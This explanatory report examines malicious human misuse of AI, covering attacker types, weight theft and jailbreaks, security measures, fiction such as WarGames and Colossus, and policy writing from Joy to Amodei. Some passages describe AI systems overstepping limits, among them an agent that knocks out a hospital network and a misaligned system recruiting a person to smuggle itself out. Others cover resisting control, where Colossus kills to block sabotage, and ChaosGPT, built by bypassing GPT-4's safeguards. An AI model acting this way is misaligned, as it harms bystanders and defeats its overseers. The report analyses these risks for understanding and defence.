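# Malicious human misuse of AI as a route to catastrophe, and whether security engineering prevents it

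## What malicious misuse is and how it could lead to catastrophe

Malicious misuse of artificial intelligence is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. The person may be a member of the public using a chatbot, a thief with a stolen copy of the system, an employee of the company that built it, or the head of that company or of a state. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that most of the misuse known by early 2025 was fraud and fakery, such as deepfakes of political candidates and scam calls that imitate a real person's voice. This report covers misuse that leads to catastrophe, meaning mass death, comparable destruction, or an illegitimate seizure of power that is hard to reverse.

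AI models have come closer to enabling severe harm. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that, on early evidence, frontier models (the most capable at a given time) did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause such harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that during 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give real help to novices building biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Developers now treat AI-enabled catastrophe as a practical matter, though none of this shows that anyone has caused one.

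### Misuse, accident, negligence and misalignment

Suppose a hospital keeps its opioids in a locked cabinet, and someone dies of an overdose. If a nurse misread a label, the death was an accident. If she propped the cabinet open because the lock slowed her down, and a confused visitor took the drugs, she was negligent. Her act was malicious only if she took a vial in order to kill. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), makes similar distinctions: negligent people know the rules and ignore them, accidents come from honest error, and malicious people act for gain or out of a grievance.

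AI also introduces misalignment, which the cabinet cannot illustrate. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose an automated dispenser replaces the cabinet and has somehow learned to keep the queue short. It hands out drugs nobody prescribed because that empties the waiting room. The patient still dies, but no human intended the death.

Shah and colleagues sort these risks by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI, and in a mistake there is none. They sort this way because the remedies differ. For example, checking identities and closing accounts may stop a poisoner but won't fix a faulty dispenser.

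Some real cases will mix misuse with misalignment or mistakes. A man with a grudge might tell an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) to knock one company's website offline. The agent might then find that the company shares equipment with a regional hospital network, and take that network down as well. The man's order was malicious misuse regardless of what followed, but he didn't intend the harm to the hospitals. That extra damage looks like misalignment if the agent in some sense registered that it was going beyond what he wanted, and like a mistake if it didn't. Shah and colleagues expect many such mixtures. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle itself out of the company that built it. They suggest applying the protections for both risks, which in the man's case would mean keeping him from using the agent and limiting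 what the agent may do for anyone.

### What counts as a catastrophe

California has put figures on the word. Its Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, obliges large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". An archive of AI legislation reproduces the text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

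- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe, and not all developers use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for such laws, uses a version of the Californian figures (50 deaths, without the serious injuries, or $1 billion). But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to the gravest risks, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, a financial threshold hundreds of times higher.

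On a plain reading, the second item on California's list excludes a hacker who steers a model step by step through a billion-dollar attack, because a human supervised throughout. It probably covers the man with the grudge, who gives his order and goes to bed, though a court might read "meaningful" more generously. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and its list does not include a seizure of power. It therefore supplies a usable figure but leaves out some of the danger that worries many people who write about misuse.

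### How one person's intent could turn into mass harm

Many people have wanted to cause mass death, but very few have succeeded. Shah and colleagues attribute this largely to institutions. Police and intelligence services make some attacks impossible, and the prospect of prison deters others. They give several reasons why capable AI might weaken these protections. It could give people weapons expertise and something like a large workforce, which they previously lacked. It could help attackers avoid detection, although it may help those trying to detect them just as much, and the paper leaves open which effect would be larger. It is also arriving faster than laws and monitoring practices can adapt.

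Their remaining reason is that automation makes bad actors less dependent on other people's help. One driver can use one car as a weapon today, and they suggest that one person might command a fleet in future. The same reasoning applies to would-be dictators, who have usually needed a great many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A ruler with obedient machines would need fewer of them.

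Biological weapons draw the most concern because a contagious agent spreads by itself and is hard to defend against. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also ranks them first. It argues that a cyberattack alone probably could not come near to killing everyone, and that the greater danger is that one might give attackers access to, for example, a nuclear arsenal or the information needed to make a pathogen. Nuclear weapons are harder for an attacker to make. OpenAI points out that a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, however good a model's explanations are.

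### Who the attackers are, and how they reach a model

Five kinds of actor recur in the debate. A lone individual has little money, no laboratory and no colleagues who could advise him or report him. An organised group, such as a terrorist organisation or a criminal gang, can divide up the work and pay for skills. A state has intelligence services, computing power and patience, and some states can build strong models of their own. An insider has legitimate access to a system and uses it against the interests that access was meant to serve. The fifth kind is the leader of a company or a government, who doesn't need to get past security because the security staff work for him.

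All of them want to use a capable model, and a model is a file. It consists largely of the model weights, a vast collection of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Stealing weights has advantages over stealing a vial of a drug, because nothing is missing afterwards and the thief can use the file repeatedly and copy it for others.

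There are four ways to get access to the capability. The most common is to use a hosted model, which people reach over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then refuse requests, ask questions or record who is asking. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a refusal trained into the model or a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. It is universal if it works across most requests in a field.

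Another way to get access is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, run and alter. No provider screens the user's requests, and the user can retrain the model. Shah and colleagues note that further training can often remove the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model, through hacking or physical theft, gains the same control over a system that its developer meant to keep private. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights by the most capable attacker it should withstand. Finally, a developer's staff already have internal access, and they may be able to reach versions of a model that are never released to the public.

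The table pairs each actor with the ways that suit it best. These are tendencies, and a determined actor will take whatever is easiest.

| Actor | Likeliest way to the capability | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Hosted model, with a jailbreak; open-weight model | Cheap, and needs no accomplice |
| Organised group | Open-weight model; hosted model; sometimes theft | Can pay for equipment, skills or a bribe |
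| State | Theft of weights; open-weight model; models of its own | Has professional spies and computing power |
| Insider | Internal access; carrying weights out | Already trusted, and knows the defences |
| Leader | Internal access | Decides who else has access, and on what terms |

80,000 Hours thinks the actors at the top of this table are less likely to produce new weapons of mass destruction than those at the bottom, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control the strongest systems. But it says terrorists or rogue states might still jailbreak a model, steal one, or use open weights.

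The rows also combine. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what vetting people can teach us about AI, argue that the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. They add that most known insiders turned only after they had joined. So a nurse who passes every check on her first day may be selling keys three years later, and a state that cannot break into the pharmacy may offer her money for access instead.

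### The locks on the cabinet

Most of the argument about AI misuse relies on a few ideas that security engineers have long used. One is access control, the rules and technical measures that determine who may use or alter a system, and to what extent. On a hospital ward, for example, a badge reader and a list of authorized badges control access. AI developers can apply access control to customers as well as staff. Under trusted access, only vetted users get the dangerous capabilities, just as only some doctors may prescribe certain drugs.

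Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires, so a nurse's badge opens the drawer for her own ward during her own shift. If she turns malicious or somebody steals her badge, only that drawer is exposed. For anything too dangerous to entrust to one person, the two-person rule requires two people to agree before the cabinet opens. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights, alongside encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logs. Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to reach the weights alone, and propose that researchers do their ordinary work through controlled interfaces, much as nurses might request a dose from a machine instead of taking it from the shelf themselves.

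Defence in depth means using several protective layers, so that an attacker must defeat all of them. A hospital drug cabinet might have a lock, a camera, a log of each opening and a weekly stock count by a pharmacist. For a hosted AI model, the layers might be trained refusals, monitoring of users and protection of the weights. Shah and colleagues add a layer outside the company, such as using AI to repair weak points in critical infrastructure, so that an attacker who gets hold of a dangerous model can do less with it. The layers give much less protection if a single failure can defeat several of them, as when one master badge opens the cabinet's lock, switches off the camera and edits the log.

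The usual definitions of insider threat and misuse are least helpful for people who have insider access or decide who gets it. CISA describes insider threat as harm to the insider's own organisation, but a chief executive who uses the company's model to help take over a country may not be harming the company. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm "against the intent of the developer", which leaves little room for a developer whose leaders have the bad intent. Both definitions are meant to protect an organisation, and neither fits the case where the organisation itself is used to cause harm.

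Better engineering could even make that case worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider AI that surpasses humans in virtually all intellectual work and is powerful enough to dominate humanity, which is a large assumption. They point out that nobody can set up a dictatorship with AI that won't reliably follow orders, so making AI more obedient also makes it more useful to a tyrant. In principle, they argue, some ways of aligning AI would not increase the risk of misuse, but many current techniques plausibly do. Security measures may have a similar effect, because they protect a model from thieves and outsiders but leave it available to whoever is in charge. If they work well, that person may be the only one who has it.

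Which of these actors, then, does security engineering stop, and which does it leave free or even strengthen?

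## How fiction depicts people using AI to cause catastrophe

Novelists and filmmakers have explored versions of that question for about a century, although the best-known AI stories, such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, are about machines that turn on humanity, which is misalignment rather than misuse. In a smaller group of stories, the machines do more or less what somebody tells them, and the harm comes from the person giving the orders. Six of those stories follow, and then two in which a designer worried about tampering or misuse and locked the machine against it. Four questions help in comparing them: who gives the order, how that person got access, which security measure failed, and what stopped the attack, if anything did.

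### Villains who hold the keys

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), Joh Fredersen rules a city from a tower while workers tend its machines underground. The workers have begun to gather around Maria, a young woman who tells them to be patient. Fredersen has an inventor, Rotwang, give a robot Maria's face to discredit her and sow discord. Fredersen runs the city and Rotwang built the robot, so neither man has to break into anything. But Rotwang hates Fredersen for marrying the woman he loved, and he uses the robot for revenge. The robot persuades the workers to wreck the Heart Machine, which keeps the city running, and their homes flood with their children still inside.

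One safeguard works briefly when the foreman of the Heart Machine shuts its gates against the mob, but Fredersen orders him to open them. In the end Fredersen's son and the real Maria get the children out, and the mob burns the robot. Fredersen had assumed that a machine somebody else built would be loyal to him. Rotwang's robot has something very like what AI researchers now call a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group.

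*Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) sets the same problem in a modern security agency, the fictional SHIELD. The agency is about to launch three flying warships that will kill dangerous people before they act, and an algorithm picks the targets from personal records. Alexander Pierce, one of the officials in charge, secretly belongs to Hydra, a fascist conspiracy that has grown inside the agency for decades. The algorithm actually selects the millions of people likely to resist Hydra.

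Access control at SHIELD works well. When Nick Fury, the agency's director, grows suspicious and tries to open files on the project, the computer denies him access, citing his own authority. But the agency's staff vetting fails, and nobody outside the project can check whom the weapons would shoot.

Captain America uses the loudspeakers to tell the staff whom they are working for, and a technician refuses to launch the ships with a gun at his head. His refusal gains very little time, because the gunman can start the launch himself. The scene fits Shah and colleagues' worry that automation will let bad actors do without willing helpers. The heroes win by replacing the ships' targeting hardware so that the ships fire on each other.

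### A back door and an angry engineer

In *WarGames* (1983), David Lightman, a teenage hacker in Seattle, is searching for computer games by telephone when he reaches an unidentified computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The US military has given this computer, WOPR, control of its nuclear missiles, but WOPR does not distinguish between a simulation and a war. David causes the danger by accident, but a malicious person could have got in the same way. WOPR could be reached through an outside phone line, and its designer, Stephen Falken, had left a back door, a hidden way past the normal login, with his dead son's name as the password.

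The failure I'd call most instructive, if a report could have favourites, comes earlier.

In the opening scene of *WarGames*, the Air Force runs a surprise drill and many missile officers prove unwilling to turn their launch keys. Engineers treat this as a fault and give control to a computer, WOPR. When WOPR later tries to work out the launch codes, no officers are left in the silos to refuse. Nobody can unplug it, because losing power would make the missiles fire. Falken and the teenagers avert the war by persuading the generals to wait and see whether the incoming Soviet missiles are real, then having WOPR play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

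In "Hated in the Nation", a 2016 episode of the British series *Black Mirror*, bees are close to extinction, and a company called Granular has built robot replacements for the British government. Garrett Scholes, an engineer who worked on the robots, is angry that online abuse drove a colleague to attempt suicide, and he takes control of the swarm. He invites the public to use a hashtag to name people they think deserve to die, and each day the robots kill the person named most often.

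The bees can find a particular person because the government made facial recognition for mass surveillance a condition of its funding. Scholes only had to take over a capability the state had already paid for. The emergency shutdown also fails. Investigators find what looks like a way to switch the bees off, and a detective warns that Scholes probably wants them to use it. Her superior uses it anyway, and the swarm kills the 387,036 people who had used the hashtag. Nothing stops Scholes from carrying out the attack, though another detective eventually tracks him down abroad.

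### Attackers whom nobody can arrest

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), the attacker, a rich computer game designer named Matthew Sobol, has died of brain cancer before the story begins. He left behind a daemon, which is a program that runs unattended in the background. It monitors the news for reports of his death and then starts to carry out his plan. It kills two programmers, recruits living helpers through Sobol's online games, and gets into company networks, where it threatens to destroy the data of firms that resist.

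In *Daemon*, Sobol's access came from his trade, since players had willingly installed his software. Deterrence fails because no court can punish Sobol after his death. The program isn't especially clever. It mostly waits for events that Sobol foresaw and responds as he instructed, and its human recruits supply the judgement it lacks. Nobody has stopped it by the end of the novel. Any rule that looks for a malicious user would also be hard to apply here, because the only person who intended the first murders is dead.

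*Slaughterbots* (2017) is an eight-minute video made to support arms control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It opens with a product launch, where an executive demonstrates tiny, cheap drones that recognise a person's face and kill them. Later, somebody uses swarms of the drones against politicians and student activists, and the authorities cannot establish who. The video doesn't explain how the attackers got the drones. It shows no security failure, because the drones work as the executive promised.

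The video drew over two million views on YouTube, and its makers screened it that same month at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva. They were arguing for limits on this kind of weapon, and the story suits that purpose because nobody in it has a good defence once the drones are cheap and plentiful.

### Machines locked against their own operators

Most of these disasters would be harder to bring about if nobody could tamper with the machine. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) depicts a machine that nobody can tamper with. Charles Forbin designs a computer to run the American nuclear arsenal, and the government seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and a barrier of lethal radiation. The barrier keeps out Forbin as well as spies and saboteurs.

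Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines demand a connection. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Forbin's colleagues try to overload Colossus, and technicians try to disable warheads under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus detects both attempts and kills people in response. Nobody ordered the machines to do any of this, so it is misalignment, but it is relevant to misuse because every protection against a saboteur also works against the designer when he has good reason to sabotage the system.

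In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch builds an AI surveillance system, the Machine, for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He distrusts the officials who will use it, so he designs it to give them only the social security number of somebody involved in a coming act of terrorism. They cannot search it for their enemies, alter it or see how it reached its answer.

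The lock on the Machine holds fairly well, but it doesn't solve the problem. Officials decide for themselves what to do about a number, and some of them kill to keep the programme secret. Finch's business partner adds a back door because he wants to prevent the ordinary murders that the Machine also predicts and the government ignores. Finch's precautions also don't apply to Samaritan, a rival system with no such restrictions. A private company later gets hold of it and manoeuvres the government into connecting it to the surveillance feeds.

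Finch shares Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry about obedient AI. Forbin has the opposite problem, since nobody can correct a system that its operators can't redirect. Neither story includes a comfortable position between the two, though fiction writers have little reason to include one.

### What the film counts measure

AI appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade and was villainous roughly half the time, a share that has stayed constant for seventy years, according to *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in Stat Significant, a newsletter on data and popular culture. The figures come from a model trained for the article to identify AI characters in over 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and class them as friend or foe. The article gives no error rate for the model, so the figures are best read as approximate.

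Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied a smaller sample in more detail. They found 113 films by searching the Internet Movie Database for keywords on robots and AI, then ran 565 pages of synopses through software that sorted passages into six groups by the words they shared. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", held 27% of the classified passages. It featured words such as "shoot", "door" and "gun", and came mainly from films like the *Terminator* series. A group they named "support", mostly *Star Wars*, held 22%. The smallest, "institution", held 8% and included *Colossus* and *WarGames*. These percentages are shares of text, so they don't show how many of the films have a hostile machine.

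Neither count separates machines that rebel from machines that obey a villain. Stat Significant would presumably class both Rotwang's robot and the Terminator as foes. Peiro and colleagues arrange their groups on two scales, from individual machines to whole systems and from helping humanity to harming it, but neither scale shows who gives the orders. For example, they associate *Star Wars* with AI as a tool in humanity's service, although their sample includes the prequels, in which armies of droids invade planets on their masters' instructions.

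Both methods probably miss some misuse stories because the AI in them is often more a tool than a character. *The Winter Soldier* is not among the 113 films, although its plot centers on an algorithm that selects millions of people to kill.

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, comes closer to the distinction. It sorts the material into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One hope is dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over others, and the matching fear is uprising, in which the machines turn on their owners. Misuse fits the hope better than the fear, because it is dominance from the point of view of the people subjected to it. Fredersen's workers, for example, have far more to fear from a robot that works for Fredersen than from a robot uprising.

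None of this research establishes how common the misuse plot is. The counts do suggest that many films are about whether the machine is good or evil, and that researchers have mostly studied the same question.

### How *WarGames* reached the White House

One of these films, *WarGames*, had a traceable effect on security policy. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote the cyber war history *Dark Territory*, told the story to the online business magazine Knowledge at Wharton. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release in June 1983. At a White House meeting a few days later, on 8 June according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

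According to Kaplan, this led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan issued on 17 September 1984 as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive warned that foreign nations were extensively using technology to break into electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, responsible for reviewing and approving security standards. The government was to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, help private firms.

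New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks this among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington. The timing supports some influence. An apparent early draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983 in the agency's archive, less than three months after Reagan's question.

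But the film was not the only cause. The directive doesn't mention it and continues work begun under an earlier presidential directive. Congress was also pressing for revised federal guidance, a need stressed in an April 1984 House subcommittee report that is cited in testimony by the GAO, Congress's auditing office. New America and MEL Magazine both rely on Kaplan for the White House scene, so they add little independent support. Kaplan also puts the signing ten months after Vessey's answer, but the dates are fifteen months apart.

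Experts already knew about the danger. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned that information could not be kept secret on a network with many unsecured access points. The team building the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, asked its managers not to impose a security requirement. Years later the screenwriters for *WarGames* asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that the real computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officer always wanted to work from home at the weekend and left a connection open. He added that "the only completely secure computer is a computer that no one can use", a description that nearly fits Colossus.

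So the film contained nothing that a specialist couldn't have told the government sixteen years earlier, but it prompted a president to ask. Its effect was limited. Some members of Congress disliked giving the NSA so much authority and had the policy rewritten. Kaplan says official interest then lapsed until about 1997, when an NSA team used commercially available equipment to break into the Defense Department's networks in an exercise.

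### What a story can be evidence for

A story can reveal a gap in a list of precautions. Someone who has planned only for thieves may not have considered that an attacker might want them to trigger an emergency shutdown, or that a weapon's owners might be the conspirators. One example is enough to reveal such a gap, provided every step in it could happen. The most important step in *WarGames*, the outside line, was credible because Ware vouched for it. However, his assurance would have been just as credible in a memo, and no such expert vouched for the robot bees.

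Fiction doesn't help us estimate how often people will use AI to cause catastrophe. Evidence should change an estimate only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another, and thrillers in which security fails are about equally likely whether catastrophic misuse is going to be common or extremely rare. Screenwriters would write them in either case, because a film in which security stops the attacker immediately would have little plot. No technical safeguard stops the attack in any of the six misuse stories, but that reflects the demands of plot rather than how well real safeguards work.

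A reader who discounts the security failures in these stories as dramatic convenience has the same reason to discount the rescues. Real defenders can't count on a computer learning from noughts and crosses that war is futile, or on a hero reaching the last warship in time.

Detail also misleads by making a story feel more convincing while making it less probable. The massacre in "Hated in the Nation" happens only if a government puts facial recognition in its bees, an engineer can seize the whole swarm, investigators cannot take it back, and a shutdown sets off the attack. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the full sequence would have one chance in sixteen, and even odds are generous. That doesn't show that misuse in general is unlikely. Many other sequences could also end in mass death, and defenders have to worry about all of them, so the plausibility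 of one story is a poor guide to the total risk.

The attackers in fiction are also often insiders. Rotwang, Sobol and Scholes all helped to build what they misuse, and Falken built the back door that David finds. Writers have good reason to make the inventor the villain, since the story then needs one fewer character and the villain's access is already explained. Real insiders may or may not resemble these characters, and the organised groups and foreign intelligence services that worry security staff get much less attention in these eight works. Scenarios written by policy researchers have the same weakness wherever the only support for a step is that the plot requires it.

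## How policy writing describes the danger, and who doubts it

Early policy writing about misuse drew on fiction. In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, the software engineer Bill Joy (2000) recalled a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, takes revenge by spreading a contagious plague. Joy also discussed Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

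Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials, closely guarded information or large facilities, which kept them mostly in the hands of states. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need only knowledge. He also expected their products to copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared it would empower "extreme individuals".

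Joy worried about intelligent machines mainly as possible successors to humanity, and did not yet think of AI as a source of dangerous knowledge. But he did quote at length a prediction by Kaczynski, himself a lone killer, that a tiny elite might control the machines, stop needing anyone else's labour and decide to exterminate everyone else. Joy admitted that he saw some merit in the prediction. The debate therefore included both the lone killer and the all-powerful ruler from the start.

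### Building dangerous AI on purpose

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated AI itself as the weapon. He sorted dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and by whether the cause was human intent, a mistake, their surroundings, or self-modification.

Among the dangers created "on purpose" before release, he listed armies that build machines to kill and saboteurs with access to a harmless project, who might be programmers, testers or even janitors. After release, a user might order a safe system to do harm, or a hacker might reverse its goal, so that a system meant to cure cancer causes it. Activists might let an unsafe system out of a laboratory because they think it deserves freedom.

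Yampolskiy argued that deliberate malevolence is the most dangerous of these paths and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every flaw that might arise by accident. At most, this shows that the worst system someone could design is at least as bad as the worst that could arise by mistake, not how likely anyone is to design it. A malicious designer also can't deliberately include flaws he doesn't know how to build, though these could still arise by accident. Yampolskiy is more convincing against critics who dismiss the dangers of AI as side effects that better engineering will remove, because engineers don't remove dangers they put there deliberately.

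*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, based its classification on his. Its example of deliberate harm after release is someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. Using one to plan a massacre would fall in the same category, because the categories record causes, not scale.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and groups that might want to build a dangerous AI. They include armies, governments, corporations, doomsday cults, and even AI safety researchers seeking to justify their funding. The paper follows the computer security custom of publishing attacks so that defenders can prepare, but it leaves out design details that might help an attacker.

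Pistono and Yampolskiy thought that secret source code and the lack of an expert board to review projects would help all of these people. An international ban would not necessarily stop them, because a group would need only one small state to stay out of it. Pistono and Yampolskiy preferred open code, but conceded that it could let people with little skill turn a safe system into a harmful one, and did not claim to know how to solve that problem.

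### Twenty-six authors and a cleaning robot

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first attempt at a comprehensive survey of the subject. Yampolskiy was one of its 26 authors, as were Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. The report covered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and some new ones possible.

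Email fraud shows how AI can make misuse more dangerous. Before AI, a criminal could send one crude message to a million people, or study a single rich victim and write her a convincing one. Tailored messages worked better but took skilled labour, so few people received them. An AI program that studies the victims lets the criminal send convincing messages to as many people as the crude ones reached.

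Brundage and colleagues also thought AI might make people more willing to attack. Someone who sends a machine doesn't have to be present or look at the victim, and is harder to trace. They note that even military drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen, often develop post-traumatic stress. If a machine spares attackers that experience, more people may be willing to attack.

In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot enters the underground car park of a German ministry at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own robots, so it joins them unnoticed and helps with the cleaning. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives up to her and explodes, killing her and wounding her staff. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody bought it with cash, but they have no further leads.

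This scenario is more believable than most of the films, because almost everything it needs was already on sale in 2018. But it is much smaller in scale, with one minister killed. To cause a catastrophe in the same way, the attacker would need a lot of robots and explosive, and each extra purchase would give the police another chance to notice.

### Rare motives and large numbers

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers much larger disasters. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few household materials. He considers it luck that real bombs need fissile material,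 which is hard to make.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (now well over a billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

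He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people in that range of motives who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He infers from the law of large numbers that such people exist. If each of *N* people who could cause a disaster has a small, independent chance *p* of trying, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people could create a new pathogen today. Suppose one in a million people with this ability would use it to kill on a vast scale (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). The chance that at least one of the 30,000 tries is then about 3%. If AI raised their number a hundredfold, to three million, the chance would be about 95%.

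This calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely as the experts to want a massacre, and it counts attempts, many of which might fail. Much of the disagreement about misuse is over these two points.

Bostrom thinks that general protection against inventions of this kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warn that governments frightened of terrorists could overcorrect with such surveillance and end up as entrenched totalitarian regimes. They call this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by private citizens.

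### A pandemic story and a real agent

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate bottom-up misuse with a story about a biotechnology start-up that shares a biological design model with approved researchers. The full model soon leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to make a lethal virus but lacked the expertise. It uses the model to design the virus, learn how to produce it in quantity and overcome every obstacle to spreading it, and millions of people die.

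The story is deliberately vague so as not to inspire anyone, which is reasonable, but it lacks the details a sceptic would want. The leak is easy to believe, but it is much harder to believe that people with no expertise make a new virus correctly from instructions, and that it then behaves in human beings as the model predicted. Both are stated in the story without support.

They also describe a real case. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody used open-source software to bypass the model's safeguards and turn it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT. It was told to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter to win people over. It got no further because it couldn't plan far ahead, hack computers, or survive and spread on its own.

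ChaosGPT is weak evidence about motive. It shows that someone will tell a capable model to destroy humanity within weeks of getting access to it, but not that the person will mean it. The reliance on Twitter suggests that this user wasn't serious. Sincerity may not matter much, though, because if an agent could carry out such an order, a prankster would be about as dangerous as a fanatic. Bostrom's list of reasons why someone might destroy a city includes wanting to see what would happen.

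### Ability and motive

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, tied these strands together. He asks the reader to imagine AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Suppose these geniuses obey whoever employs them. Amodei, who took his starting point from Joy, then argues roughly as follows:

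1. Mass destruction takes both ability and motive.
2. The two rarely occur in the same person.
3. AI can give the ability to people who lack it.
4. Among the many people who would then have the ability, sooner or later someone will have the motive.

A deliberate attack requires both ability and motive, which nobody seriously disputes. Amodei is more tentative about how rarely one person has both. He reasons that a person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable character and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001.

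But many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against Amodei's claim. He replies that only able people succeed at difficult crimes. If 1,000 people want to commit an atrocity that requires a doctorate, and only ten of them have one, every successful attacker will have a doctorate even though 99% of those who wanted to attack had none. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the education of past attackers can't confirm his claim. His better evidence is that crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, attract plenty of unskilled people. But those people mostly wanted to kill people around them, which doesn't show that they would have wanted to kill millions.

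Experiments can test whether AI supplies the missing ability. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He worries less about a model reciting facts than about one that guides a beginner over weeks or months, as technical support might guide a customer through a computer repair. A model can't supply materials, so society could instead stop an attacker by restricting access to them, but at present it often wouldn't. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request containing genetic material from a dangerous virus.

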